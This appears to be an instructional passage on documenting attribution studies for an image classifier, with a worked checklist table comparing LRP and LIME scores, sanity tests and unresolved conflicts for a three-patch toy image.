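The survey's checklist for attribution studies has ten items. Three describe the question: the model and output, the features and how they are displayed, and the reference. Four describe the method: what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling, the mathematical properties, and the computing budget and random seeds. The last three cover a randomization test, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses. The checklist has no item for conflicts that remain after these ten are addressed, so the version below adds one.

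| Item | Entry for the image 111 |
|---|---|
| Question | Which patches raise or lower the score of the first class in this image? |
| Output | Logit of the first class, 4 |
| Regions and display | Three separate patches, signs kept, no clipping |
| Absence | Gray, encoded as zero |
| LRP | LRP-0 in both layers, no biases: 4, 3, −3. Second run with LRP-α1β0: 1.33, 1.67, 1 |
| LIME | Equal weights, no penalty: 2.5, 2.5, −1.5. R² is 0.83, and the surrogate predicts 4.5 for the full image |
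| Seeds | None, because LIME used all eight masks |
| Tests passed | LRP-0 and LIME have the right sign for every patch when it is removed alone. In the deletion test, LRP-0 has an area of 2.25, against an average of 1.5 for all orders. The heatmaps change with the class |
| Tests failed or inconclusive | LRP-α1β0 has the wrong sign for patch 3. Randomizing the top weights keeps or exactly reverses LRP-0's ranking in three draws out of four, so three patches are too few for this test |
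| Conflicts left standing | LRP-0 ranks patch 1 first, single removal ranks patch 2 first, and LIME has them tied |
| Probable cause | h1 switches off when patch 1 loses more than half its brightness |

For a photograph, the LIME entry would also list the segmentation and mask settings, and the seeds entry would add the range of each important coefficient over repeated runs. A failed test belongs in the table even if the report drops the explanation that failed it. Otherwise readers can't tell how many explanations the user tried before choosing one.

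The report can then conclude for this image, "Patches 1 and 2 raise the score and patch 3 lowers it. The score is more sensitive to small changes in brightness in patch 1, but it changes more when all of patch 2 turns gray than when all of patch 1 does."
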